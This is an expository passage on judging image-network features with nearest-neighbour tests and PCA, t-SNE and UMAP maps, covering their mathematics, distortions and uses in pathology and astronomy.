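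The model randomisation test checks whether the neighbours depend on what the network has learned. It ranks all training examples by similarity to a query, once with the trained network and once with a copy with random weights. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and a correlation near 0 means they are unrelated. Ranking by raw pixels scores exactly 1 because it doesn't use the network. Last-layer Euclidean distance scored 0.05 and 0.07 for the two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Euclidean distance over all hidden layers scored 0.79 on MNIST and failed the test, perhaps because early layers preserve much of the similarity between pixels even when their weights are random.

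The pass mark was lenient enough that last-layer Euclidean distance passed despite a correlation of 0.62 on one of the tabular data sets. A pass shows that the trained weights affect the ranking, but not that the neighbours reflect how the network reached its prediction.

In the identical class test, the most similar training example must belong to the class that the model predicted for the query. The identical subclass test checks for finer distinctions. Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original classes into two groups and trained the models to predict only the group, so cats and frogs might share a label. For each correctly classified query, the most similar training example had to come from the same original class, so a cat had to match another cat.

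| Measure | Randomisation test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, raw input | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Euclidean distance, last layer | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine similarity, last layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Dot product, last layer | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Cosine similarity, all hidden layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Dot product of gradients | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
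| Cosine similarity of gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

On the seven neural networks, last-layer Euclidean distance is slightly better than raw input at finding the right subclass, with about 0.63 against 0.61. The averages above show the reverse, 0.631 against 0.644, because the raw-input average includes all 13 models, while the last-layer average excludes logistic regression, which has no hidden layers. The last layer's large advantage for classes almost disappears for subclasses.

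The averages also mix images with text and tables. The results for the two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 are more relevant here.

| Measure | Same class, MobileNetV2 | Same class, small network | Same subclass, MobileNetV2 | Same subclass, small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, raw pixels | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Euclidean distance, last layer | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
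| Dot product, last layer | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Cosine similarity, all hidden layers | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

If each merged group contains five of the ten original classes, a random image from the correct group has the right subclass about 20% of the time. Nearest neighbours chosen by last-layer Euclidean distance matched the subclass only moderately more often, at 29% and 35%. As with the leopards in the previous section, the training loss does not reward separating cats from frogs once they share a label. Including the earlier layers raised the match rates to 71% and 50%, so those layers still separated many of the original classes.

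The distinction may also survive in the last layer without affecting distance much, as it did when Yang and colleagues merged classes. A classifier trained to recover the original classes can rely on the few directions in which they differ, whereas Euclidean distance combines the differences along all directions.

Hanawa and colleagues treat the two class tests as checks on plausibility, because many people would find it absurd to justify calling a cat an animal by showing a frog. For someone inspecting the last layer, however, the frog may be the correct result. If the network doesn't separate cats from frogs in that layer, an accurate display should show frogs among the nearest neighbours of cats.

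Requiring several neighbours to match the query is a stricter test than requiring one. In MobileNetV2, the ten nearest training images by last-layer Euclidean distance all belonged to the predicted class for 98% of the queries, compared with 30% in the small network. Almost no query in either network had all ten neighbours from its own subclass.

### Why the dot product did badly

The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so a long vector can score highly even when its direction is wrong. Hanawa and colleagues give a condition under which this is certain to happen. An unsuitable training example u beats a suitable one s for the query q whenever

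‖s‖ < ‖u‖ · cos(q, u)

In the earlier example with three images, C has length 13 and a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the query, and the product of the two is about 11.2. C therefore ranks above any vector shorter than 11.2, whatever that vector's direction. This includes B, which has length 10 and points in exactly the same direction as the query.

With last-layer features, the dot product found a same-class image for only 20% of the queries in the small CIFAR-10 network, against 75% for Euclidean distance. In MobileNetV2, both reached 100%. Gradient measures built on dot products also had problems in the small network, where they kept returning the same few training images with exceptionally long gradients, whatever the class of the query. Like hubs, these images appeared as neighbours of many unrelated queries, but here the cause was the length of their gradients.

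Cosine similarity removes the effect of length, which is part of the reason why the cosine of gradients did so well. It also has access to the labels. Let p be the vector of predicted probabilities, and let e be a vector with a 1 for the example's label and 0 for every other class. The residual is r = p − e. Hanawa and colleagues show that in logistic regression the cosine of two gradients splits into two factors. The same algebra applies to the weights W of a convolutional network's linear classifier, where it gives

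cos(gradient, gradient′) = cos(r, r′) · cos(h, h′)

Suppose a network gives a query probabilities of 0.67 for "cat", 0.24 for "dog" and 0.09 for "boat". The method uses the predicted class as the query's label, so the query's residual is (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09). A training image labelled "cat" with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has the residual (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and its cosine similarity with the query's residual is 0.99. A training image labelled "dog" with probabilities of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09 has the residual (0.24, −0.33, 0.09), and its cosine similarity is −0.86. Feature vectors from a ReLU never have a negative cosine similarity, so the dog image's total score cannot be positive, however closely its features match the query's.

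The score of 0.996 in the identical class test therefore depends heavily on label information that distances between feature vectors do not include. Labels cannot explain the result for subclasses, where the residual factor alone did no better than chance. Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of gradients for explaining predictions with similar examples. It is less suitable for inspecting the last layer, because it also depends on the labels and, when computed over all the weights, on the other layers.

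### What a row of neighbours can hide

Every query has a nearest neighbour, even when nothing in the reference set resembles it. For about nine in ten CIFAR-100 test images, the training image returned by Barz and Denzler's search was not a duplicate, and one could tell only by looking at the pair. The row of neighbours for a query with no real match can look as orderly as a row of good matches.

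The contents of the reference set also limit what the neighbours can reveal. If every leopard in the set stands on yellow grass, a row of leopards cannot show whether the network matched the animal or the grass. Adding images of leopards on snow, and images of yellow grass without leopards, would help distinguish the two. Duplicate photographs can also fill a row and make a single match look like several.

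Most papers show neighbours for only a handful of queries. If five randomly chosen queries all return sensible neighbours, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, because at that rate all five would succeed about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). With 100 successes out of 100, the corresponding limit is about 3%. These limits hold only for random queries. Authors often select examples to illustrate a point, and the failure rate can't be estimated from examples chosen that way. Barz and Denzler avoided the problem by using every test image as a query.

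Readers also can't tell how near the neighbours are when a row is shown without distances, as in the AlexNet figure. Suppose two queries each return five leopards, and all feature vectors come from a ReLU and have length 1, so that no distance can exceed 1.41. In one row the distances run from 0.10 to 0.15 (cosine similarities of about 0.99), and in the other they run from 1.05 to 1.10 (cosine similarities between 0.40 and 0.45). Without these numbers the two rows look equally convincing. Even with them, a reader needs a standard of comparison, such as the typical distance between a held-out image and its nearest neighbour in the same reference set.

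## How PCA, t-SNE and UMAP draw a map of the features

A map shows the whole reference set at once. PCA calculates the position of every point directly from a formula, while t-SNE and UMAP start with a rough arrangement of points in the plane and improve it step by step.

### PCA and explained variance

PCA first computes the average feature vector of the reference set, m, and the covariance matrix

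S = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ − m)(hᵢ − m)ᵀ

where n is the number of images and hᵢ is the feature vector of image i. The eigenvectors of S are directions at right angles to one another, and the eigenvalue λ of each direction is the variance of the data along it. PCA takes the two directions with the largest eigenvalues, u₁ and u₂, each of length 1. The position of image i on the map is

yᵢ = (u₁ · (hᵢ − m), u₂ · (hᵢ − m))

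No other projection onto a plane preserves more of the variance. The explained variance is the share that this one preserves:

(λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)

Here D is the number of coordinates in a feature vector. Suppose D = 3 and the variances along the three principal directions are 6, 3 and 1. A two-dimensional PCA map keeps the first two directions, so it explains (6 + 3)/10 = 90% of the variance. Two images that differ only in the third direction appear at the same point on the map.

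The share of variance explained by the first two components varies widely between data sets. De Bodt and colleagues drew PCA maps of several collections. For mouse brain cells, the first two components explained 49.1% of the variance, and the map clearly separated three major classes of cell. For paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, converted by a language model into vectors of 768 numbers, they explained 6.6%, and the map was a blur. On a map of human genomes, some populations overlapped in the first two components but separated along the third, so plotting further components can help.

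Explained variance does not measure how well a map separates the classes, because PCA doesn't use the labels. If the feature vectors of leopards and jaguars varied more with lighting than with species, the main axis would follow the lighting.

PCA gives the same map for the same data, apart from mirror images, and the user only has to choose the number of components. A new image can be added to an existing map without moving any other point, because u₁, u₂ and m stay fixed. *Conventional Machine Learning versus Deep Learning for Magnification Dependent Histopathological Breast Cancer* applies PCA to 4,096-number feature vectors from VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, and to 550 hand-designed measurements of the same breast tissue images, to compare the two visually.

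### How t-SNE decides who is a neighbour

Multidimensional scaling, which dates from the 1950s and 1960s, is a method for placing the points so that distances on the map match the distances between feature vectors. De Bodt and colleagues explain that it often fails because of distance concentration. t-SNE uses the distances only to work out which images are neighbours, and how strongly.

For each image i, t-SNE gives every other image j a weight:

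p(j|i) = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖hᵢ − hₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum in the denominator runs over all images except i, so the weights for image i add up to 1. They follow a Gaussian curve, which falls very quickly with distance, and σᵢ sets its width.

The user does not set σᵢ directly but chooses one perplexity for the whole map, and t-SNE finds the σᵢ that gives each image this perplexity:

perplexity = 2^H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

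H is the entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly they are spread. If k neighbours share the weight equally and all other images have zero weight, the perplexity is exactly k, so perplexity acts as a soft count of neighbours.

Suppose an image has only three others around it, at squared distances of 1, 1 and 9. With 2σ² = 1, the exponentials are 0.368, 0.368 and 0.0001, and dividing by their sum gives weights of about 0.5, 0.5 and 0. With 2σ² = 10, the third image's weight rises to about 0.18.

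| Squared distance | Weight if 2σ² = 1 | Weight if 2σ² = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 9 | 0.0002 | 0.18 |
| **Perplexity** | **2.0** | **2.8** |

At a perplexity of 2, the search stops near the first value of 2σ². Raising the perplexity to 2.8 widens the curve until the third image also counts as a neighbour.

Since every image has its own σᵢ, the weights depend on relative distances within a neighbourhood. If the three squared distances were 100, 100 and 900, then 2σ² = 100 would give the same weights as in the first case. A tight group and a loose group can therefore have the same weights in the rest of the algorithm.

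If image i is an outlier, its weight for another image, p(j|i), may be large even though the reverse weight, p(i|j), is almost zero. t-SNE averages the two weights to get vᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2, then divides by n to get pᵢⱼ, so that the values for all pairs add up to 1. Most programs use a perplexity of 30 by default, and modern ones save time by computing weights only for each image's nearest neighbours, using three times as many neighbours as the perplexity.

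The exact weights matter little. *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (Böhm, Berens and Kobak, 2020) replaced them with equal weights for every pair in which one image was among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. On MNIST, the map looked almost identical to the usual one.

### How t-SNE arranges the points

t-SNE also needs a measure of closeness on the map. If dᵢⱼ is the distance between points i and j in the plane, then

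wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dᵢⱼ²) and qᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ / Z

where Z is the sum of w over all pairs. This curve is a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives the method its "t". It falls much more slowly than a Gaussian. For w to drop to 0.01, two points have to be about 10 units apart, whereas exp(−d²) reaches 0.01 at a distance of only 2.1.

The slow fall helps because a plane has much less room than a space with thousands of dimensions. A point in the plane can't have dozens of neighbours that are all equally close to it and far from each other. A Gaussian on the map, as in the earlier method SNE, squeezes moderately distant points towards the middle. The t-distribution lets them move outwards with little increase in the loss. Van der Maaten and Hinton present this reduced crowding as one of the method's main improvements.

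t-SNE then looks for positions that make the q values as similar as possible to the p values. It measures the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

This sum is zero when the two sets of values are identical, and it penalises separating true neighbours more than putting distant points together. A pair of true neighbours that the map has separated, with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, adds 0.23 to the sum. A pair of distant points that the map has put together, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.1, adds nothing by itself. It does some harm indirectly, because all the q values must add up to 1 and less remains for other pairs.

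To reduce the divergence, t-SNE uses gradient descent, which moves every point a little in the direction that lowers the divergence fastest, and repeats this hundreds of times. Up to a constant factor, point i moves by

Σⱼ vᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (yⱼ − yᵢ) + (n/Z) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ² (yᵢ − yⱼ)

The first sum pulls the point towards its neighbours. The second pushes it away from every other point, including its neighbours, which stops the map from shrinking to a dot.

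The pull between two neighbours is proportional to d/(1 + d²), where d is their distance on the map, so it is weak when they are far apart. It is 0.5 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 100. If two halves of a natural group start on opposite sides of the map, they may therefore stay separate.

Early exaggeration reduces this risk. For the first 250 steps, programs usually multiply the attraction by 12, so that similar points gather into clusters before the repulsion spreads them out. Starting with all the points very close together also helps. Z is then about n², which makes the repulsion factor n/Z tiny, and the factor grows as the map expands. By the end of a run on MNIST, it had reached about 0.01.

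Computing the repulsion exactly means calculating it for every pair of points, or 1.25 billion pairs for the 50,000 images in Karpathy's map. In *Accelerating t-SNE using Tree-Based Algorithms*, Van der Maaten (2014) reduced this work with the Barnes-Hut algorithm, which treats a distant group of points as a single point. The work then grows only slightly faster than the number of images, which made maps of millions of points possible.

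### UMAP's neighbour graph

McInnes, Healy and Melville published UMAP in 2018. It starts with a graph that links each image to its k nearest neighbours, with k = 15 by default. Each link has a weight:

g(j|i) = exp(−(D(i,j) − D(i,1)) / σᵢ)

D(i,j) is the distance between the feature vectors of images i and j, and D(i,1) is the distance from image i to its nearest neighbour. Subtracting D(i,1) always gives the nearest neighbour a weight of 1. UMAP chooses σᵢ so that the weights for image i add up to log₂ k, which is about 3.9 for 15 neighbours. Images outside the list get a weight of zero.

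The two directions of a link can have different weights, so UMAP combines them:

gᵢⱼ = g(j|i) + g(i|j) − g(j|i) · g(i|j)

Weights of 0.8 and 0.5, for example, give a combined weight of 0.9. On the map, UMAP measures closeness with wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + a·dᵢⱼ^(2b)), where a is about 1.6 and b about 0.9 by default. This is close to the t-SNE curve, which has a = b = 1.

According to the original description, UMAP then minimises a cross-entropy:

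−Σ [gᵢⱼ log wᵢⱼ + (1 − gᵢⱼ) log(1 − wᵢⱼ)]

The first term pulls linked images together, and the second pushes unlinked ones apart. Almost all pairs are unlinked. Among 50,000 images with 15 neighbours each, at most 750,000 of the 1.25 billion pairs have a link. UMAP therefore samples pairs instead of going through them all. It picks each link with a probability equal to its weight and moves the two linked points closer together. For each link it picks, it chooses five points at random and moves one end of the link away from them.

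### The loss that UMAP really minimises

The sampling looks like a harmless shortcut, but Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, showed that it changes what the algorithm does. They calculated the average effect of the random steps. Attraction has the intended weight, gᵢⱼ, but repulsion is far too weak. For a slightly modified UMAP that draws practically the same maps, its weight is

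(sᵢ + sⱼ) · m / 2n

instead of 1 − gᵢⱼ. Here sᵢ is the total weight of the links of image i, and m is the number of random points per link. With s = 3.9, m = 5 and 50,000 images, this comes to about 0.0004, whereas the stated loss has a weight of almost 1. In a data set of cells from a small worm, the stated repulsive weight averaged 0.9999, and the largest effective one was 0.0043.

With so little repulsion, the best position for a linked pair is almost as close as possible, even if the link is weak. The closeness that UMAP actually aims for is

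gᵢⱼ / (gᵢⱼ + repulsive weight)

With a repulsive weight of 0.0043, the target is 0.995 for a strong link of 0.9 and still 0.96 for a weak link of 0.1. Unlinked pairs have a target of zero. UMAP's targets therefore form a nearly binary version of the neighbour graph, which loses most of the information about how near each neighbour was.

Damrich and Hamprecht tested this by reversing the weights in the worm data, so that the most distant neighbour on each list had the strongest link and the nearest the weakest. The map hardly changed, and they thought it was perhaps slightly better. They also gave UMAP 1,000 points that already lay in a plane, spread evenly over a ring, and started it from the correct layout. UMAP narrowed the band of the ring almost to a line. The stated loss for this result was about 70,200, higher than the 63,000 for a layout with every point infinitely far from every other,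 so the algorithm can't have been minimising that loss.

Damrich and Hamprecht suggest that UMAP's maps work so well because of the accidental balance between attraction and repulsion. But a UMAP map of last-layer features mainly shows which images are on each other's neighbour lists. Thin strands and very compact clusters can come from the excess attraction and may not exist in the features.

### From strong repulsion to strong attraction

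Böhm and colleagues showed that t-SNE can produce maps similar to UMAP's if its attraction stays stronger than usual throughout the run, not only in the early phase. They multiplied the attraction by a factor ρ and drew maps of the 70,000 MNIST images. With ρ = 1, which is ordinary t-SNE, the ten digits formed ten clusters with little white space in between. With ρ = 4, the clusters shrank, the gaps widened, and similar-looking digits formed two groups, 4/7/9 and 3/5/8. With ρ = 30, all the clusters were connected.

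UMAP's map closely resembled the one for ρ = 4. The match held on other data sets, and the correlation between distances on the two maps exceeded 0.94 at the best value of ρ. To check that sampling was the cause, Böhm and colleagues wrote a version of UMAP without sampling. With the full stated repulsion, the points spread out even more than in t-SNE. Cutting the repulsion to a ten-thousandth of that strength produced a map much like the usual UMAP.

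The balance affects whether the map shows separate groups or a continuous range. In one experiment, Böhm and colleagues generated 20 clusters of points arranged along a line in 50 dimensions. They used random starting positions and no early exaggeration to isolate the effect of the balance. Ordinary t-SNE showed 20 clear clusters but lost their order. With ρ = 30, the order was nearly perfect, but the clusters almost disappeared. Stronger attraction also lowers neighbour recall, so Böhm and colleagues recommend ordinary t-SNE for studying fine clusters and local neighbourhoods.

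For last-layer features, the right balance between attraction and repulsion depends on the question. Someone looking for subgroups within the leopard class would want more repulsion, while someone studying a gradual change, such as the severity of a disease, would want more attraction.

### Settings and starting positions

| Setting | Method | Usual or tested values | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
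| Perplexity | t-SNE | 5 to 50, often 30 | More neighbours pull on each point |
| Number of neighbours | UMAP | 5 to 50, often 15 | More emphasis on large-scale structure |
| Minimum distance | UMAP | 0 to 0.5 | Points within a cluster spread out |
| Exaggeration, ρ | t-SNE | 1 after the early phase | Tighter clusters, with more links between them |

Webb, Lei and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network*, warn that changing the perplexity can radically alter a map. If a class has only 20 images in the reference set, each image has 19 others from its class, too few for a perplexity of 30. t-SNE then has to give some weight to images of other classes, and the class may merge with its surroundings. A very low perplexity has the opposite risk, since a few chance neighbours can be enough to form a clump. UMAP's number of neighbours has a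 similar role.

UMAP's minimum distance sets a and b in the closeness curve, so it only affects how tightly the points pack and does not change the neighbour graph. Webb and colleagues drew small pictures of white blood cells in place of points, and used a high minimum distance to keep the pictures from overlapping.

The starting positions can matter as much as any of these settings. t-SNE and UMAP both improve the map step by step, and they can get stuck in different final arrangements depending on where they start. In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues start t-SNE from random positions and caution that some outliers may appear from one start and not from another. A PCA map, shrunk to a tiny size, is a better start for t-SNE than random positions because it gives the clusters a sensible rough layout. UMAP by default starts from Laplacian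 eigenmaps, another method based on the neighbour graph. Kobak and Linderman, cited by Damrich and Hamprecht, found that this start explains UMAP's reputation for better large-scale layouts, and that t-SNE does about as well from a similar one.

Starting maps from the same positions also helps in comparing them. Rauber and colleagues wanted to follow the same images through successive layers of a network. Separate random starts would have moved the clusters around for reasons unrelated to the features. Starting each map from the previous one gave later maps an unfair advantage, because they began closer to a good solution. They therefore drew one map of the first layer and used it as the start for every layer.

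Unlike PCA, standard t-SNE has no formula for placing a new image. The user has to add the image to the reference set and draw the map again, which can shift the other points.

### Separation by depth and training

An early use of t-SNE on convolutional features was to compare layers. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) trained a close copy of AlexNet and mapped its features for ImageNet validation images, which it had not trained on. They mapped features from the first pooling layer and from the sixth layer, one step before the last-layer feature vector. They coloured the points by broad category because a thousand class colours would have been unreadable. The images clustered clearly by category in the sixth-layer map, but not in the maps of the first pooling layer or of two sets of hand-designed image features.

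They then mapped photographs from SUN-397, a collection of scenes, with the same network. Indoor and outdoor scenes formed separate regions, although the network was trained on object labels that did not include this distinction. The evidence is visual, and the separation was not scored, but this map is more informative than one that separates the trained classes because it shows structure that was not in the training labels.

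Webb and colleagues drew a UMAP map for every layer of a small convolutional network that distinguishes two types of white blood cell with 95% accuracy. The two types separated more with depth and were already well separated from the seventh layer onwards, which the researchers took as a sign that the network might have more layers than it needed. One group of cells stood apart even in the first layer, probably because those cells were easy to recognise by eye.

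Rauber and colleagues quantified such comparisons with the neighbourhood hit, the average share of a point's six nearest neighbours on the map that belong to its own class. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, a trained fully connected network scored 53% in its first hidden layer and 67% in its last. The last hidden layer scored 21% before training.

On MNIST, the same test gave a neighbourhood hit of 89% for raw pixels, 84% for the last hidden layer before training and 98% after it. Handwritten digits are easy to tell apart from their pixels alone, so even a network with random weights produces a map with ten neat clusters. Such a map would be weak evidence of learning, which is why the untrained network is an important comparison.

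Poor separation on a map does not prove that the features are poor. On a map of a convolutional network's CIFAR-10 features, the neighbourhood hit was 53%, although the network classified 79% of the test images correctly. Its linear classifier uses the full feature vector, which two coordinates can't fully represent.

### Tissue types and stages of disease

In medicine, people have used maps both to look at features and to make decisions. In *Visualizing histopathologic deep learning classification and anomaly detection using nonlinear feature space*, Faust, Xie and colleagues (2018) retrained the later layers of VGG-19 to recognise 13 classes of tissue in microscope images from brain surgery. They cut the slides into square tiles and used t-SNE to map the last-layer features of 350 to 600 training tiles per class. The types of normal brain tissue formed one large group and the tumours another.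 Repeating the sampling and the training produced similar layouts.

The clusters on this map look cleaner than the data, partly because the tiles came from the training set, where one would expect tighter classes. Faust and colleagues also removed tiles that lay among tiles of another class on the map, because these might have wrong labels or show several tissues.

They then used the map for diagnosis. For each new slide, they added at most 100 tiles to the data and redrew the map. They assigned a tile to a class if at least 85% of its 25 nearest neighbours on the map belonged to that class, and otherwise treated it as an outlier. A statistical test on the tiles then produced a diagnosis, a shortlist of possible diagnoses or the result "undefined".

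The network's class probabilities gave the right diagnosis for 84% of the 147 test slides and a wrong one for 16%. The map gave the right diagnosis for 68%, a wrong one for 4%, and no single diagnosis for the rest. Tiles from a tumour type missing from the training data tended to fall in the empty space between clusters. PCA worked less well for this because its map had no such gaps.

The comparison somewhat favours the map, because the method based on class probabilities had to classify every slide. Rejecting slides with low probabilities would also have reduced its errors, though Faust and colleagues argue that the cut-off would be hard to choose in advance. Relying on empty space to detect unfamiliar images is risky in general, because t-SNE can also place them inside an existing cluster.

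Maps can also show an order among classes. *Development of an artificial intelligence-based method for the diagnosis of the severity* maps features from chest X-rays of dogs with a heart valve disease. With both t-SNE and UMAP, the middle stage lay between the milder and the more severe stages. Three equidistant classes would have formed a triangle, so the result suggests the features reflect severity. The study proposes that this order excludes a confounder, but anything else that increases steadily with severity would produce the same order.

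### Groups that nobody had labelled

The strongest case for drawing a map is that it can reveal groups nobody was looking for. De Bodt and colleagues quote the statistician John Tukey, who called the eye "the best finder we have of the wholly unanticipated". They treat patterns found by eye as hypotheses to test further, and give examples from their own work, such as clusters of retracted papers on a map of scientific abstracts.

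Rauber and colleagues mapped the last-layer features of 2,000 SVHN test images from a convolutional network with 94% accuracy. Each digit formed two clusters instead of one. When they looked at the images, they found dark digits on a light background in one cluster and light digits on a dark background in the other. The labels don't record this difference, and the researchers knew of no earlier publication that mentioned it, although hundreds had used the data set.

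Nearest-neighbour inspection could easily have missed the split. The neighbours of a dark 3 on a light background would be other dark 3s. These look like good matches, so a viewer would have little reason to ask whether light 3s were missing. The map shows both clusters at once, in the same colour.

Rauber and colleagues then tested whether the difference made classification harder for the network. They converted every image into a picture of its edges, which looks much the same for dark and light digits, and trained new networks on these pictures. The double clusters disappeared. As the map had led them to predict, accuracy rose, by 0.65 percentage points for the convolutional network and by 3.96 points for a fully connected one. Edge pictures also remove other variation, such as colour, so the gain may not come entirely from removing the contrast between digit and background.

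The map also helped with individual errors. The convolutional network misclassified only two of the training images on the map, and one of them had the wrong label.

Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) use a map in a similar way but make weaker claims about it. In *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, they trained a convolutional network to tell real changes in the sky, such as supernovae, from false alarms. Each input is two small images, a reference picture of a patch of sky and what remains after subtracting that reference from a new picture. They applied UMAP to the output of the network's final hidden layer.

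Real events and false alarms formed two broad regions, with most of the errors near the border. The false alarms also fell into recognisable groups. One contained paired bright and dark spots, which arise when the new picture and the reference are slightly misaligned. Another contained mostly negative values, a sign that the subtraction had removed too much light. The network had separated these kinds of false alarm even though the training data had only two labels.

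Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues tried 20 combinations of UMAP's number of neighbours and minimum distance and picked one by how widely the points spread out. They say this criterion only avoids cramped pictures and does not measure the quality of the features. They also warn against reading much into long distances on the map, and note that the example images beside it match their marked regions only approximately. They measured accuracy on a separate set of 306 hand-labelled objects. The method classified 304 of these correctly after combining repeated observations of each object.

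## What two-dimensional maps distort

Rauber and colleagues had good reason to trust the double clusters on their map of house numbers, because they checked them against the images and retrained the networks. The map alone would have been weaker evidence. If feature vectors form well-separated clusters, t-SNE will show them, and this has been proved under certain conditions. But t-SNE can also show clear clusters when the feature vectors are almost equally far apart, and a two-dimensional map usually loses much of the detail about which images are neighbours.

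### When t-SNE is certain to show clusters

The first proof concerns early exaggeration, the opening phase in which t-SNE multiplies the attraction between neighbours. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, assumed that all points start close together and that every pair within a cluster has a weight pᵢⱼ above a certain minimum. They proved that the diameter of a cluster on the map then shrinks exponentially until it is at most

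c · h · (α Σⱼ pᵢⱼ + 1/n)

Here α is the exaggeration factor, h is the step size, n is the number of points and c is a constant. The sum runs over the points j in other clusters. In well-clustered data these weights are close to zero, so each cluster shrinks almost to a dot.

Two clusters could still contract to the same dot, although Linderman and Steinerberger considered this extremely unlikely from a random start. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, ruled it out by also tracking the centre of each cluster. They call a map a full visualisation if any two points in a cluster are at most half as far from each other as they are from any point outside it. t-SNE with early exaggeration produces such a map with high probability if no cluster is very small and the data meet two conditions:

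- **Spherical clusters.** Each cluster has a typical squared distance, b. No two of its points have a squared distance below b/(1 + γ), and each point has at least 51% of the cluster within b.
- **Separation.** The squared distance between points in different clusters is at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of the two values of b.

γ sets how much the distances within a cluster may vary. With 50,000 images and γ = 0.1, points in different clusters must be about 1.44 times as far apart as points typically are within a cluster.

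This requirement is modest in high dimensions. Suppose each cluster is a Gaussian cloud in 4,096 dimensions with a variance of 1 in every direction. Its radius is about √4,096 = 64. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, t-SNE can separate two clouds if their centres are only 4,096^(1/4) = 8 apart, whereas a random projection onto a plane requires a distance of about 64. Arora and colleagues illustrate the difference with ten clouds whose centres are half a radius apart, which PCA merged into one mass and t-SNE drew as ten clusters.

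t-SNE can even separate groups that have the same centre. If one Gaussian cloud is between 1.5 and 10 times as wide as another around the same point, t-SNE still shows nearly all of the narrower cloud as a visible cluster. Two classes that look separate on a map may therefore differ in how tightly they pack, and not in where they lie.

Real features may not meet the theorem's conditions. For example, two copies of one photograph have a distance of zero, which violates the first condition. The theorem then does not apply, though t-SNE may still work. Bergam and colleagues cite experiments by Yang, Chen and Corander in which t-SNE, even after reasonable tuning, did not properly show the clear clusters in real data sets. Those data sets did not satisfy the separation conditions.

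The proofs also use different settings from ordinary software. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) points out that the exaggeration factor grows in proportion to the number of points in the theoretical papers, while programs usually fix it at 12. Linderman and Steinerberger recommend a factor of about a tenth of the number of points, or 5,000 for a map of 50,000 images, with a step size of 1 instead of the usual 200. They calculate that the usual settings satisfy their conditions up to roughly 20,000 points. With more points, the clusters contract more slowly, so the opening phase may end too early.

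Neither theorem covers data that vary continuously. Linderman and Steinerberger ran a standard t-SNE program on a simple line in three dimensions. Because the points started in random positions, the line became tangled during the opening phase, and t-SNE could not untangle it later. When they used their own settings, t-SNE recovered the line.

They also found that early exaggeration behaves like spectral clustering, which groups points using the eigenvectors of a similarity matrix. According to *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy* (2026), Cai and Ma later proved a close version of this link. Because spectral clustering and t-SNE do much the same thing, finding the same groups with both is weaker confirmation than it seems.

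### Why clear clusters can come from weak separation

Someone reading a map has to infer in the reverse direction, from clusters on the map to clusters in the features. Linderman and Steinerberger say that if clustered data produce k clusters on a map drawn with a large exaggeration factor, the data contain exactly k clusters. But they assume that the data are clustered, and they define clusters by the weights pᵢⱼ rather than by distances. Bergam and colleagues showed that the weights can indicate strong clusters when the distances hardly do.

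Suppose we add the same constant, C, to the squared distance between every pair of images. The weight that image i gives to image j becomes

p(j|i) = exp(−(dᵢⱼ² + C) / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−(dᵢₖ² + C) / 2σᵢ²)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between their feature vectors. The factor exp(−C/2σᵢ²) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The weights stay the same, and so does their perplexity, which means that t-SNE chooses the same σᵢ as before. From there on, every step of the algorithm is identical.

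If an image has one neighbour from its own class at a squared distance of 1 and one from another class at a squared distance of 4, adding 100 to both gives squared distances of 101 and 104.

| | Original | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distances | 1 and 4 | 101 and 104 |
| Distances | 1 and 2 | 10.05 and 10.20 |
| Ratio of the distances | 2 | 1.015 |
| Weights if 2σ² = 1 | 0.953 and 0.047 | 0.953 and 0.047 |

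In the original data, the image from the other class is twice as far away. After the change, it is only 1.5% farther away, but the map is the same.

We can construct feature vectors with these new distances by giving each image its own extra coordinate, equal to √(C/2) for that image and zero for all others. Any two images then differ in two of the new coordinates, and each difference adds C/2 to their squared distance, for a total of C. For C = 100, √(C/2) is about 7.07.

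Random noise has nearly the same effect if it is independent for each image and spread over many coordinates. Bergam and colleagues drew samples from two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the dimension increased, the distances between samples became almost equal, yet t-SNE still produced much the same two clusters. This can help reveal groups that noise would otherwise hide, but it also means the map cannot show how large the noise is compared with the difference between the groups.

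To measure the strength of clusters, Bergam and colleagues used the silhouette score. For one point it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

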